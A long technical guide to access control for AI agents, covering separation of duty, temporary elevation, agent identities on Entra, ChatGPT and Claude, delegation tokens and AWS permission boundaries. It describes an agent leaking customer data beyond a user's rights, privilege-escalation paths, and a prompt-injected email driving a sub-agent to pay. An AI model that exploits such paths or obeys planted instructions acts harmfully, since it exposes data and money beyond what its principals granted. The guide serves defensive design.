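What Ben can edit determines how close he gets to the upper bound. If he can edit only the agent's instructions, he can do whatever its current tools allow. If he can add a command shell, he can do everything the agent's role allows. If he can add credentials, he can sign in as the agent directly.

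Microsoft's identity service, Entra, creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, while each agent's identity holds permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes tests in which the owner of a blueprint could add a new secret to it and then act as the agents made from it. One of these agents could assign directory roles, and the owner's account became Global Administrator, with control of the whole tenant. This required no software flaw, because managing credentials is part of an owner's job.

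Running an agent can sometimes give a person access that their own role doesn't. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that colleagues build and share inside ChatGPT. The builder can have each user sign in to a connected app, such as a mailbox, or can connect one shared account for everyone. OpenAI warns that if the builder connects a personal account, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read data or take actions as the builder. It recommends a service account with limited access. Agents in Slack must use shared connections, and while an agent is live there, only its owner can add or update its apps.

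The division in the table follows from this. Ben can edit the test copy freely because its role gives it no access to anything valuable. His draft can access real files only after Ana has compared the draft's tools with the live agent's role.

### Static and dynamic separation of duty

Two roles conflict if one person could do serious harm by using them together. Under static separation of duty, nobody may hold both. In the formal model, if r₁ and r₂ conflict, no user u has both (u, r₁) and (u, r₂) in UA. Under dynamic separation of duty, one person may hold both roles but can have at most one of them active in any session.

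Static separation suits the roles for drafting a change and deploying it. It makes staffing harder, because Ben can't stand in for Ana if she is ill. Dynamic separation is more flexible and limits the damage from a stolen session. A thief who takes over Chen's approver session can't use it to rewrite the agent.

It does little against Chen himself, though. If he also had an editing role, he could sign in as an editor, plant an instruction, sign out, sign in as an approver and approve the result. Each session would obey the rule. The company needs a rule here that whoever drafted a particular change can't release it or approve the deletions it causes. Such a rule needs a record of who did what, and CheckAccess doesn't use one.

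Role hierarchies can also defeat static separation of duty. If a "platform owner" role inherits from both the drafting role and the releasing role, one assignment gives a person both powers. A conflict check therefore has to include inherited roles as well as directly assigned ones.

### Extra access for an hour

Some powers are necessary only occasionally. Suppose a clean-up run fails and Ben needs to look at the real files in `work/temp/`. Permanent read access would expose them on all the days when nothing is wrong. Just-in-time elevation would give him the access for an hour:

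1. **Request.** Ben names the role, the folder, the length of time and the failed run that he is investigating.
2. **Approval.** Someone other than Ben checks that the request fits the problem. The system then assigns the role with an end time.
3. **Expiry.** The system removes the role at that time, without relying on anyone to remember.
4. **Record.** A log keeps the request, the reason, the approver's name, the start and end times, and what Ben did in between.

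Microsoft, whose July 2026 advice recommends the same method for agents, warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. AWS places just-in-time elevation with automatic revocation at the fourth of five maturity levels, and giving each agent its own role at the second. A company whose agents still share logins with staff should separate those logins before it adopts just-in-time elevation.

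Access can continue past its scheduled end time. If Ben has access from 10:00 to 11:00 and obtains one-hour credentials at 10:59, they may work until 11:59 unless the system also cancels open sessions. Role changes can also take up to 5 minutes to spread in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, and up to 15 minutes in Claude's Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic.

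Ben might also use the hour to create a key that still works after the hour ends. Anthropic's *Admin API* explains that a personal key stops working when the company removes its user, but a workspace key continues to work. Expiry and the checklist for departing employees should therefore both cover any keys and accounts that the person created while elevated.

### Approvers, owners and emergencies

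AWS's advice for agents that need approval included multi-factor authentication, signed decisions and approval tokens that expire. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder for anyone with Chen's password to approve in his name. It also helps if the agent controls a browser where Chen is logged in, as long as the agent can't access the second factor. A signature that covers the exact file and operation prevents the agent from using an approval for one file to delete another.

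Expiry guards against changes between an approval and the action it permits. Suppose Chen approves the deletion of `report.tmp` at 9:00, and at 11:00 one of Ben's programs writes a new file under the same name. An approval without a time limit would let the agent delete the new file at noon. A ten-minute limit would prevent this, and tying the approval to the file's contents would also protect a new file written within those ten minutes.

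Every agent also needs a person who answers for it. Microsoft requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity or blueprint, but makes technical owners optional. Microsoft says that if a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra transfers the duty to the sponsor's manager. The agent then still has a sponsor, but the manager may know nothing about it. The defaults can also undo the separation between owner and sponsor. If Ben creates a blueprint, Entra makes him its owner, and also its sponsor if his request doesn't name one. The company should name Chen as sponsor in the request.

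Emergency access is for times when the usual people or systems can't respond, such as when the login service is down. It commonly uses a separate administrator account that two people must combine credentials to open, and any use immediately alerts the rest of the staff. Emergency access can bypass approval, but it should always be recorded, and no agent should be able to reach the account's credentials.

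Stopping the agent shouldn't require the emergency account, since Ana, Ben and Chen can all stop it. Microsoft offers ways to shut down a single agent, every agent made from one blueprint, or all agents in the tenant. Chen only needs to be able to shut down a single agent. Microsoft cautions that a tenant-wide shutdown can break existing agents and push teams towards less transparent identities. It also recommends practising the shutdown, which only works if it invalidates the agent's credentials and tokens.

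These checks take time, but neither AWS's guidance on agent permissions nor Microsoft's July 2026 advice gives figures for the delay or for how often tired approvers make mistakes. If Chen spends 15 seconds on each of 200 deletions, he needs 50 minutes. If the log shows that he finished in seven minutes, he spent about two seconds on each and probably wasn't checking. Ana could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless request that he should refuse.

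The better remedy is to ask Chen less often, and only about cases that the agent's role can't distinguish, such as an unusually large file. Elevation can work the same way. The system might automatically grant Ben an hour of read-only access to temporary files and record it, while requests to change anything wait for a person's approval. If Ben needed approval even to read those files, a failure at two in the morning would tempt the company to give him permanent access.

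### Administrator roles on current platforms

Ana's table still has to fit the roles that a platform offers. Three current products handle the main powers differently:

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build | Agent ID Developers create blueprints, and owners edit them | Members with the agent-building permission | Members whose roles grant the relevant feature, such as scheduled tasks |
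| Who defines custom roles | Nobody: custom roles can't cover agent management | Owners | Owners, and anyone with "Can manage" for Identity & Access |
| Who can stop an agent without editing it | Its sponsor | Admins and Owners, who can unpublish or delete it | Owners, who can turn a feature off for the whole organisation |

#### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft lists Agent ID Administrator and Cloud Application Administrator as two roles that can manage agent identities. But Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests of who could change what, of which 60 succeeded, and found that Cloud Application Administrators couldn't control any agent object. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could make every blueprint change it tested. A company that relied on Microsoft's list could assign agent management to someone without the necessary access and overlook the access AI Administrators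 have.

The AI Administrator role deserves particular care because Microsoft also lists it among the roles an agent may hold. If the role works the same way for agents as for people, an agent with it could add credentials to other agents' blueprints. Microsoft does block agents from the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator.

Microsoft intended the Agent ID Administrator role to cover only agent-related objects, but *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, from the security firm Silverfort, reports that holders of the role could make themselves owners of any application's service principal (its identity in the tenant), add credentials and sign in as that application. Agent identities are a kind of service principal, and Silverfort suspects that a permission meant only for agent identities applied to all service principals. About 99% of the customer tenants it examined had at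 least one service principal with high privileges, although few of those tenants used the new role yet.

Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026), the same attempt now produces a "Forbidden" error. The fix doesn't affect the power of blueprint owners, which Compass Security demonstrated in May.

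Ana also can't limit the Agent ID Administrator role to one part of the organisation, such as the finance department. Companies normally set such limits with administrative units, but Microsoft says these can't contain agent identities. Microsoft suggests naming owners on individual agents instead, which brings back the problem of owners and credentials.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI has separate permissions for using agents, building them, publishing them in the company directory and publishing them with shared connections. Colleagues can have "Can chat" or "Can edit" access to each agent. This division is coarser than Ana's in one important way, because an editor can both change the shared draft and publish a new version, so Ben could release his own changes.

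He could also weaken the approval step. Actions that write to other systems require human approval by default, but according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), builders can change this, including to "Never ask". Administrators have firmer control because they decide which apps and actions are available in the workspace. For the clean-up agent, Ana would have to limit deletion in the workspace settings or in the storage service.

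Permissions from ordinary custom roles add together, as they do in Azure, so to keep builders from publishing, Ana has to make sure that no role they hold allows it. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* shows that Admins can manage groups but can't change anyone's workspace role. Because people receive custom roles through groups, an Admin could probably gain the publishing permission by joining a group whose role includes it.

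OpenAI's separate platform for developers divides access by project, but *Managing projects in the API platform* notes that organisation owners automatically become owners of every new project. A project boundary therefore can't keep an organisation owner out.

#### Anthropic

Claude's Enterprise plan lets a company split administration into eight areas, such as billing, privacy and user management, and grant most of them separately. The split has a documented exception. Anyone with "Can manage" for Identity & Access can edit roles, including their own, and can turn on a setting that gives a role all of an Owner's administrative permissions. Anthropic advises reserving it for trusted security and IT administrators. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* requires a different permission, User Management, for changing members' roles, but a person who can edit their own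 role could presumably add that one too. Ana should treat Identity & Access as equivalent to ownership when she decides who gets it. (Delegating the creation of roles safely requires a cap that the delegate can't edit.)

Some limits do apply outside that screen. Anthropic says its API for managing Enterprise members can't assign the built-in administrative roles, so a script with a key for that API can't make anyone an Owner.

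Approvals are harder to switch off in Claude than in ChatGPT. For each tool on a connected service, the company sets a policy of "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and the stricter of this policy and the member's role applies. Under "Needs approval", the member can't skip the approval request. However, the member using Claude is also the one who answers it, so it can catch a mistaken deletion by the model but won't stop a member who wants to delete the file.

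## Whose authority does an agent use?

When Chen tells the clean-up agent to delete a file, the storage service receives a request from a program acting for a person. It could check Chen's permissions, the agent's, or both. Its choice depends partly on the credentials that arrive with the request, which companies set up in three ways:

| | The agent borrows Chen's credentials | The agent acts under its own identity | The agent acts under its own identity on Chen's behalf |
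|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Whatever Chen can reach | Whatever its own role allows, no matter who asks | Whatever its own role allows, or less if the service also checks Chen's permissions |
| What the log shows | Chen | The agent | The agent and Chen |
| What happens when Chen leaves | It stops working once the company disables his account and his credentials expire | It keeps running | It stops acting for Chen once his tokens expire or someone revokes them, and keeps working for others |

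### Borrowed, own and delegated identity

Letting the agent borrow Chen's authority takes the least work, since Chen already has an account. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Within the rights that a token covers, the service can't tell the agent from Chen. A token can limit those rights, but an agent with Chen's full login can open everything Chen can, including the payroll if Chen has access to it.

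Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, objects to this in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He thinks an agent should count as a less trusted identity than its user, because it may pursue its goal in a way the user never considered, such as through a programming interface that happened to be available. His company has a commercial interest in tighter data access, but the argument is sound.

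Borrowed credentials can also hide what is using a service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical diagnostic agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's level of access. The portal opens the patient's whole record, including a video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It makes a recommendation from the text and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

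When Chen leaves, disabling his account breaks the nightly clean-up, so someone may leave it open, meaning to close it later. The company then has a working account for a former employee.

An agent with its own identity avoids that problem and suits jobs that run without anyone asking. But when many people share the agent, they all get the same access, and the log doesn't record who made each request. The jobs Chen scheduled also keep running after he leaves, so nothing prompts anyone to check whether the company still wants them.

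In what Jones and colleagues call delegation, an agent acting on Chen's behalf keeps its own identity, and the request identifies both of them. AWS supports this in AgentCore, its service for running agents. The agent submits the token from Chen's sign-in, and AgentCore verifies it and returns a new token that identifies the agent and includes Chen's details. For outside services, such as a calendar, AgentCore keeps access tokens in a vault, separately for each agent and each user. While a stored token remains valid, the agent can fetch it without asking Chen to sign in again, so the checklist for departing employees should include revoking these tokens.

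Whichever credentials the agent uses, the language model shouldn't receive them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes this a firm requirement, since prompt injection can't extract a secret from a model that never received it. The surrounding software can attach the credentials after the model has picked a tool.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT, so the company let the compiler write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

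Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, BILL. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler is the confused deputy, a program with more authority than its user, who gets it to use that authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permission to write the debugging output and Tymshare's permission to write the statistics, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which permission it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and BILL wasn't the only sensitive file in its directory.

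A shared agent can be in the same position. The Hacker News published an example contributed by Wing Security, which sells tools for monitoring agents. A company of about 1,000 people gives its marketing team an agent for analysing customer behaviour in Databricks, a data platform. The agent has broad access to serve people in different roles. John, a new hire with deliberately limited permissions, asks it to analyse churn (the rate at which customers leave). It replies with sensitive details about specific customers that John couldn't have viewed himself, and the access appears in the log as the agent's.

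The article doesn't name the company, so the story is best read as an illustration. Its claim that nothing was misconfigured is questionable, because somebody let John query an agent with access to every customer. But John only put an ordinary question to a program that had more access than he did, without attacking anything or even asking for the names.

### When agent and user must both hold the permission

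The usual remedy is to allow an action only if the agent and the user both hold the permission for it. If P(a) is what agent a's role allows and P(u) is what user u's roles allow, the effective permissions for a request from u are

E(a, u) = P(a) ∩ P(u).

Suppose the company has a monthly report with one churn figure for the whole business, and a table of 8,000 customers with their names, regions and cancellation dates. The permissions are:

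- P(agent) = {read report, read customer table}
- P(John) = {read report, read campaign plans}
- E(agent, John) = {read report}

When John asks why customers are leaving, the agent tries to open both sources. Databricks lets it read the report, but the rule blocks the table of 8,000 customer records, so John gets an answer based on the company-wide figure.

The next day, John's manager asks him for the churn rate in each of the four sales regions. John is allowed to know these rates, but the report doesn't contain them, and the agent would have to read the customer table to calculate them. E(agent, John) doesn't include reading that table, so the rule blocks legitimate work.

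Giving John access to the table would solve this but undo the protection. A better option is a tool that runs one fixed calculation under its own identity and returns only the four percentages. Once the agent and John both have permission to run it, E(agent, John) = {read report, run regional churn}. This is close to Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 idea of letting people run a procedure without giving them general access to the data.

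The tool shouldn't accept arbitrary filters, though. If John could ask how many northern customers had left and get 50, then exclude one company and get 49, he would know that company had left. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that individually authorised results can reveal such information when combined. Microsoft gives a similar warning about agents connected to several systems.

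Requiring both permissions would have protected BILL, but it would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from updating STAT, which ordinary users couldn't write to either. An agent that keeps its own activity log has the same problem. The rule should apply to what the agent does at a user's request, and a separate component with its own credentials should keep the records.

The rule also has gaps:

- **Powerful users.** If Ana uses the marketing agent and can already read everything it can, E(agent, Ana) = P(agent). The agent's own role still has to be narrow.
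- **Planted instructions.** If an email tricks the agent into doing something that both it and its user may do, the check passes.
- **No user.** When an agent starts its own work, there is no P(u) to check. Naming a person who never asked, as AWS does in its Scope 4 calendar example, makes the log misleading.
- **Several users.** Scott notes that an agent may work for several employees with different permissions. If it posts its answer in a shared channel, the safe limit is what every reader may see, which in a large channel could be almost nothing.
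- **Memory.** The rule applies when the agent fetches data. If the agent remembers the customer table from Ana's session and uses it to answer John, Databricks has nothing to refuse.

### AWS's four identity layers

"The agent's identity" can refer to several things on AWS. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* separates four layers of identity and assigns limits to three of them:

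| Layer | What it identifies | Example for the clean-up agent | Limits that belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One particular agent, as an entry in a directory | The entry `cleanup-agent` | None listed |
| Service | The IAM role under which the agent's software calls AWS | A role that can list `work` and delete in `work/temp/` | Broad limits on what the agent can do at all |
| Transaction | A single call, with its own temporary credentials | Tonight's deletions in `work/temp/logs/` | Limits for that operation, for instance through a session policy |
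| User | The person for whom the agent is acting | Chen | Limits that depend on the person, which the resource checks |

A limit placed on the wrong layer can be useless or unmanageable. If Ana tried to put every employee's personal limits in the service role, she would need a separate role for each employee or one role broad enough for all of them. If she gave the agent a broad role and relied on restricting each transaction, any part of Ben's code that requested credentials without the restriction would get all of the role's permissions. The service role's permissions should therefore be acceptable even without the other layers, which narrow them further.

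AWS describes every layer as a place to apply limits but doesn't explain why the agent layer has none. The agent's directory entry still gives it a stable name that other systems can recognise, and AgentCore uses the entry to decide which stored tokens the agent may fetch from the vault.

The user layer matters most where many tools share one role. AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools, has one execution role per gateway. If one gateway serves both the clean-up tool and a payroll tool, its role must cover both the files and the payroll, so the gateway could become a confused deputy. According to AWS, the user's own permissions still limit a call even if the gateway's role has access, the same rule that protected the customer table.

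The gateway can't enforce this alone, because it only passes the user's details along and the service behind it has to check them. If the service doesn't, it will authorize the request based only on the gateway's role, which has permission to read the payroll. AWS also notes that an application's users typically have no AWS identity, because they sign in through the application. IAM then has no record of their permissions, so the service has to read the user's details from the token or consult a separate policy service.

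Surapani and colleagues think the cloud providers' IAM systems leave a larger gap, because the final service receives the agent's identity but not the limits of what the person delegated. AgentCore's tokens close part of this gap by naming the user, but a token that names Chen doesn't show whether he asked the agent to list the files or delete them.

### Handing authority down a chain

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Chen might ask a report agent which temporary files take up the most space and have the answer emailed to him. The report agent could hand the listing to one sub-agent and the email to another:

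| Agent | What it needs for its part |
|---|---|
| Report agent | List `work/temp/`; send one message to Chen |
| Listing agent | List `work/temp/` |
| Mail agent | Send one message to Chen |

The mail agent has no reason to list files, and the listing agent has no reason to send email. If D₀ is what Chen delegated and Dₖ is what reaches the agent k hand-offs down one branch, then each hand-off should keep or shrink the set:

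D₀ ⊇ D₁ ⊇ D₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Dₖ.

The last agent's effective permissions are then Dₖ ∩ P(aₖ) ∩ P(u), where P(aₖ) is what its own role allows. Scott likewise advises that an agent shouldn't hand off all its permissions just because it is handing off a task.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. They call the general problem authority drift, meaning that the permission at the end of the chain is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than what the person granted at the start.

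In this example D₀ contains only "read the inbox", so no later set should contain "pay". The payment goes through because the finance agent's role allows it and nothing compares the request with D₀. Also checking the user's own permissions wouldn't help if the user is allowed to make payments. The request has to carry the delegated limits, and the payment service or a gateway in front of it has to check them.

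AWS doesn't automatically narrow authority from one agent to the next. When agents communicate through AgentCore's runtime, each runs under its own role, so an agent with few permissions may be able to use those of a more privileged agent by sending it messages. The log also records their sessions separately, so AWS recommends passing a shared identifier with the messages to let investigators reconstruct the chain. If one agent directly assumes another's role instead, the session name should include the first agent's identifier.

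Some tokens let an agent narrow the authority it passes on. A macaroon, for example, is a token that carries conditions on its use. The report agent could derive a narrower macaroon for the mail agent by adding a time limit and a single permitted recipient. This works only if the mail service can interpret the conditions. Surapani and colleagues found broad agreement that authority should shrink at each hand-off, but they caution that this agreement comes from a few early sources and is more a shared intuition than a settled consensus.

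### How token exchange records who acts for whom

OAuth has a standard way to swap one token for another, which Jones and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. For Chen's report, it could work like this:

1. Chen signs in, and the report agent receives a token that identifies him.
2. The report agent sends two tokens to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The subject token identifies Chen, for whom the agent is acting. The actor token identifies the agent.
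3. The server validates both and decides whether this agent may act for Chen. Chen's token may include a `may_act` entry that names who is eligible.
4. The server issues a new token for the storage service, with Chen as the subject and the report agent as the actor.
5. If the report agent hands the listing to a sub-agent, another exchange can produce a token that names all three.

The last token would include something like this:

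```
"sub": "chen",
"act": {
  "sub": "listing-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, the outer `act` is the current actor, and the inner `act` is the agent that had the task before. The actor token is optional, but if the report agent leaves it out, the exchange can only produce impersonation, and only Chen's name will appear in the new token and the log.

The chain records actors but doesn't limit access by itself. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the listing agent is allowed to see the payroll but the report agent, earlier in the chain, is not, the payroll service can't use the report agent's involvement as grounds to refuse. The authorisation server has to apply that limit when it issues the token.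 The standard allows it to issue a narrower token at each step but doesn't require it to.

An agent can also ask for too much by accident. Suppose it needs to read from an archive service and delete from a storage service. If it requests both scopes for both services in one exchange, it is asking for every combination:

{read, delete} × {archive, storage} = 4 permissions,

although it needs only two. One of the extra permissions is to delete from the archive. Two separate exchanges, each with one scope and one service, avoid this.

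The exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. As with Ben's temporary access, a token issued just before the company revokes Chen's access may keep working until it expires. A company can build a system that passes revocations on, but the standard doesn't guarantee it. The simplest protection is a short lifetime, such as the 60 seconds in the standard's main example. A server can also issue a refresh token, which lets an agent keep obtaining access while the user is away. This is useful for overnight work but risky once the user has left the company.

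### A delegation signed by the person

South and colleagues propose a more explicit record. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on top of it, and uses three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations, such as being unable to process video.
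- The **delegation token** states that this person has authorised this agent. It refers to the other two tokens and can list the limits of the task, an expiry time, an address for checking whether the person has revoked it, and an address where services can log what the agent does.

The person signs in, registers the agent with the identity provider and then signs a delegation token. These steps produce three tokens, and a service checks all of them before it grants access. The person's signature covers the limits on the agent's permissions, so the agent can't add "delete" to a permission signed as "list" without detection. In ordinary token exchange, the authorisation server decides what the new token contains, and the person may never see it.

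Chen could also give one assistant separate credentials for work and for personal use. A service could then refuse to let the assistant fill in a personal form with information from the company's files.

The design works best for limits on resources, which a service can check exactly. South and colleagues consider natural language too ambiguous for access rules, since people may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They suggest having a language model draft formal rules from Chen's instructions for him to review, but leave it to future work to test how reliably models do this. Chen could still approve those rules by reflex, as he might with deletions, so his signature proves that he approved the limits but not that he understood them.

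### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published Token Exchange as a Proposed Standard, so products can build on it now. Most of the work specific to agents is still in drafts as of October 2026. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and individuals can submit them without the IETF's endorsement.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone further than most. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol, and says systems should preserve the user's details for access decisions and audit. An IETF working group on software identity has adopted it, and a working-group version replaced the original in September 2026. The original's intended status was informational, which would make it guidance rather than a standard.

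The IETF's OAuth group is also developing a method for carrying the identities of the user and the software through a series of internal calls. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) limits this method to a single trusted domain, such as one company's systems. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), still an individual draft, proposes an extension for agents.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. In June 2026, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that Token Exchange can list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the list from one exchange to the next. They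 propose six profiles for doing so, which suggests that agreement on one is not close. An earlier draft on agents acting for users, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), expired in February 2026.

The lack of a common format can cause mistakes. In Token Exchange, `sub` identifies the person and `act` identifies the agent. AWS describes a custom method using Cognito, its sign-in service for applications, in which `sub` identifies the agent and a field called `onBehalfOf` identifies the person. A storage service that looks up permissions for whoever appears in `sub` would check Chen's permissions with Token Exchange and the agent's with the AWS method. Ana has to find out which format each service accepts and make sure the service checks both names.

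## How does a cloud boundary cap an agent's permissions?

Even when a service checks both names, the agent's own role is the only real limit on what it does for Ana, and roles tend to gain permissions over time. An IAM boundary is a limit, set outside the role's own policy, on what the role can do. If the role gains permissions beyond that limit, the agent can't use them. AWS offers several such limits, which combine by a simple rule. The rule has exceptions, and one of them can let an agent read a password that its boundary seems to block.

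### The layers on AWS

AWS lists nine types of policy. Five of them do most of the work for an agent:

| Layer | What it covers | Can it grant permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| The role's own policy | One role | Yes |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | No |
| Organisation policy (AWS's service control policy) | Every user and role in one or more accounts | No |
| Resource control policy | The resources in one or more accounts, whoever calls | No |
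| Session policy | One set of temporary credentials | No |

A permissions boundary looks like an ordinary policy, but the word "allow" in it is misleading because the boundary doesn't grant any permissions itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows everything in storage, monitoring and virtual machines, while her own policy allows her only to create IAM users. She can't do anything, because her policy and her boundary must both allow an action and they have none in common.

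A service control policy also applies to an account's root user, the full-access login created with the account, which can't have a boundary. By default, each account has a policy called FullAWSAccess, which allows everything. Ana can keep it and add denials, or replace it with a list of permitted services. AWS warns that removing it without a replacement makes every action in the member accounts fail. If she keeps it and adds denials, new AWS services are open to the company's agents unless their roles exclude them. With a list, somebody has to add each new service before anyone can use it, but that is probably worth the trouble for an account that runs only agents.

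In November 2024, AWS introduced resource control policies, which cover requests that service control policies miss (AWS, 2024). Suppose a contractor's agent signs in from the contractor's own AWS account, and a policy on `backups` gives it access. The company's service control policies don't apply to that agent, because they limit only principals in the company's accounts, but a resource control policy can still block it. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists 25 supported services, including S3 and Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys. Ordinary virtual machines aren't on the list. AWS also attaches an allow-everything policy that nobody can detach, so Ana can use resource control policies only to deny access.

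The code that requests temporary credentials supplies the session policy in the same AssumeRole call. It can pass one inline policy and up to ten managed policies.

Any of these layers can include conditions. AWS suggests several for agents, such as accepting calls only in approved regions or from an approved private network. With a network condition, agent credentials copied out of a log won't work outside that network.

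### The basic rule

AWS denies requests by default. A Cloud Security Alliance write-up distinguishes an implicit deny, where no policy statement allows the action, from an explicit deny, where a statement denies it. The deny is implicit if Ana's boundary simply omits the payroll bucket, and explicit if the boundary contains a rule that denies access to it. The agent usually gets the same error in both cases, but the two behave differently when another policy grants access.

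Leaving aside policies on the resources themselves, the agent's effective permissions are

E = (R ∩ B ∩ O ∩ C ∩ S) − D,

where

- R is what the role's own policy allows,
- B is what the permissions boundary allows,
- O is what the organisation policies allow,
- C is what the resource control policies allow,
- S is what the session policy allows, and
- D is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

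If the role has no boundary, B drops out of the formula, and S drops out if the code passes no session policy. R always stays, because the caps grant no permissions to a role that has no policy of its own.

### Working it out for the clean-up agent

Suppose the clean-up agent's role has grown since Ana wrote it, and now allows the agent to list, read, write and delete files in both buckets. It also allows the agent to create IAM roles, because a set-up script once needed to. Ana has attached a boundary that allows only storage operations. The company's organisation policy allows everything except deleting from `backups`, and its resource control policy is the default. When Chen wants a storage report, Ben's code requests a session that allows only listing and reading.

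The sets are:

- R = {list, read, write, delete, create role}
- B = {list, read, write, delete}
- O and C = everything
- D = {delete in `backups`}

The role and the boundary together leave {list, read, write, delete}, so the agent can't create roles in any session. For the reporting session, S = {list, read}, and the result is

E = {list, read}.

The denial of deletions removes nothing here, because the session policy has already excluded them. If Ben's code requests a clean-up session without a session policy, the result is

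E = {list, read, write, delete} − {delete in `backups`}.

The agent can then still delete finished project files in `work`, since nothing limits it to `temp/`. If it may write to `backups`, it can also destroy a backup by overwriting it. In S3, storing a file under an existing name replaces the old file, unless the bucket keeps earlier versions. The agent could replace last year's accounts with an empty file, and the organisation policy wouldn't stop it. Ana should deny writing as well as deletion, with an exemption for the role used by the backup software.

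Ben can also give the clean-up session its own policy, which allows only listing `work` and deleting in `work/temp/`. Before Ana fixes the organisation policy, the three sessions compare as follows:

| Request | Reporting session | Clean-up session without a session policy | Clean-up session with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| List `work` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete in `work/temp/` | No | Yes | Yes |
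| Delete elsewhere in `work` | No | Yes | No |
| Read a backup | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overwrite a backup | No | Yes | No |
| Delete a backup | No | No | No |
| Create a role | No | No | No |

The last column has the limits Ana originally wanted, even though the role is much too broad. But if an update to Ben's code drops the session policy, the agent gets the permissions in the middle column. The reporting session also poses a risk because it can read every backup, although a report on file sizes needs only a list of them.

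Combining limits can also hide excess permissions in a role. If Ben's script fails while creating a role, he might ask Ana for wider permissions. She could allow every action in the role's own policy and the script would still fail, because the boundary omits role creation. The extra permissions would do nothing until someone removed or loosened the boundary, perhaps a year later, and then they would all take effect at once.

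### When a resource's own policy gets past the boundary

A bucket or a stored password can have a policy of its own that says who may use it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, AWS adds these grants to the ones in the principal's own policy. If the policy on a bucket lets the agent read it, the agent can usually do so even if its role's policy doesn't mention the bucket. (A few resources are stricter. A role's trust policy, for instance, must itself allow the caller.)

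The formula therefore needs another set, G, for what the resource's policy grants. Where G goes in the formula depends on which identity that policy names. When the agent assumes its role, AWS creates a role session with its own name, and the session makes the requests. Cloud Security Alliance points out that the role itself, strictly speaking, never makes a request. A resource's policy can name either the role or the session.

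If it names the role, AWS adds the grant to the role's permissions before applying the boundary and the session policy:

E = ((R ∪ G) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O ∩ C) − D.

If it names the session, AWS adds the grant afterwards:

E = (((R ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ G) ∩ O ∩ C) − D.

In the second formula, the boundary and the session policy reduce G only if they explicitly deny it. The same is true of a grant that names an IAM user, an older kind of AWS identity with its own long-term login.

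According to AWS (2025), AWS first looks for an explicit deny in any applicable policy. It then checks the resource control policies, the organisation policies, the resource's own policy, the role's policy, the permissions boundary and the session policy, in that order. An allow in the resource's own policy can end the process before AWS reaches the permissions boundary, but the organisation-wide caps still apply because AWS has already checked them.

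Suppose Secrets Manager holds the password to the payroll system. The clean-up agent's role doesn't mention secrets, and its boundary covers only storage. Someone on the payroll team then edits the secret's own policy:

| Whom the secret's policy allows | The boundary doesn't mention secrets | The boundary explicitly denies access to secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role | Refused | Refused |
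| The agent's role session | Allowed | Refused |
| Everyone, on condition that the caller is using the agent's role | Allowed | Refused |
| An IAM user with the same boundary | Allowed | Refused |

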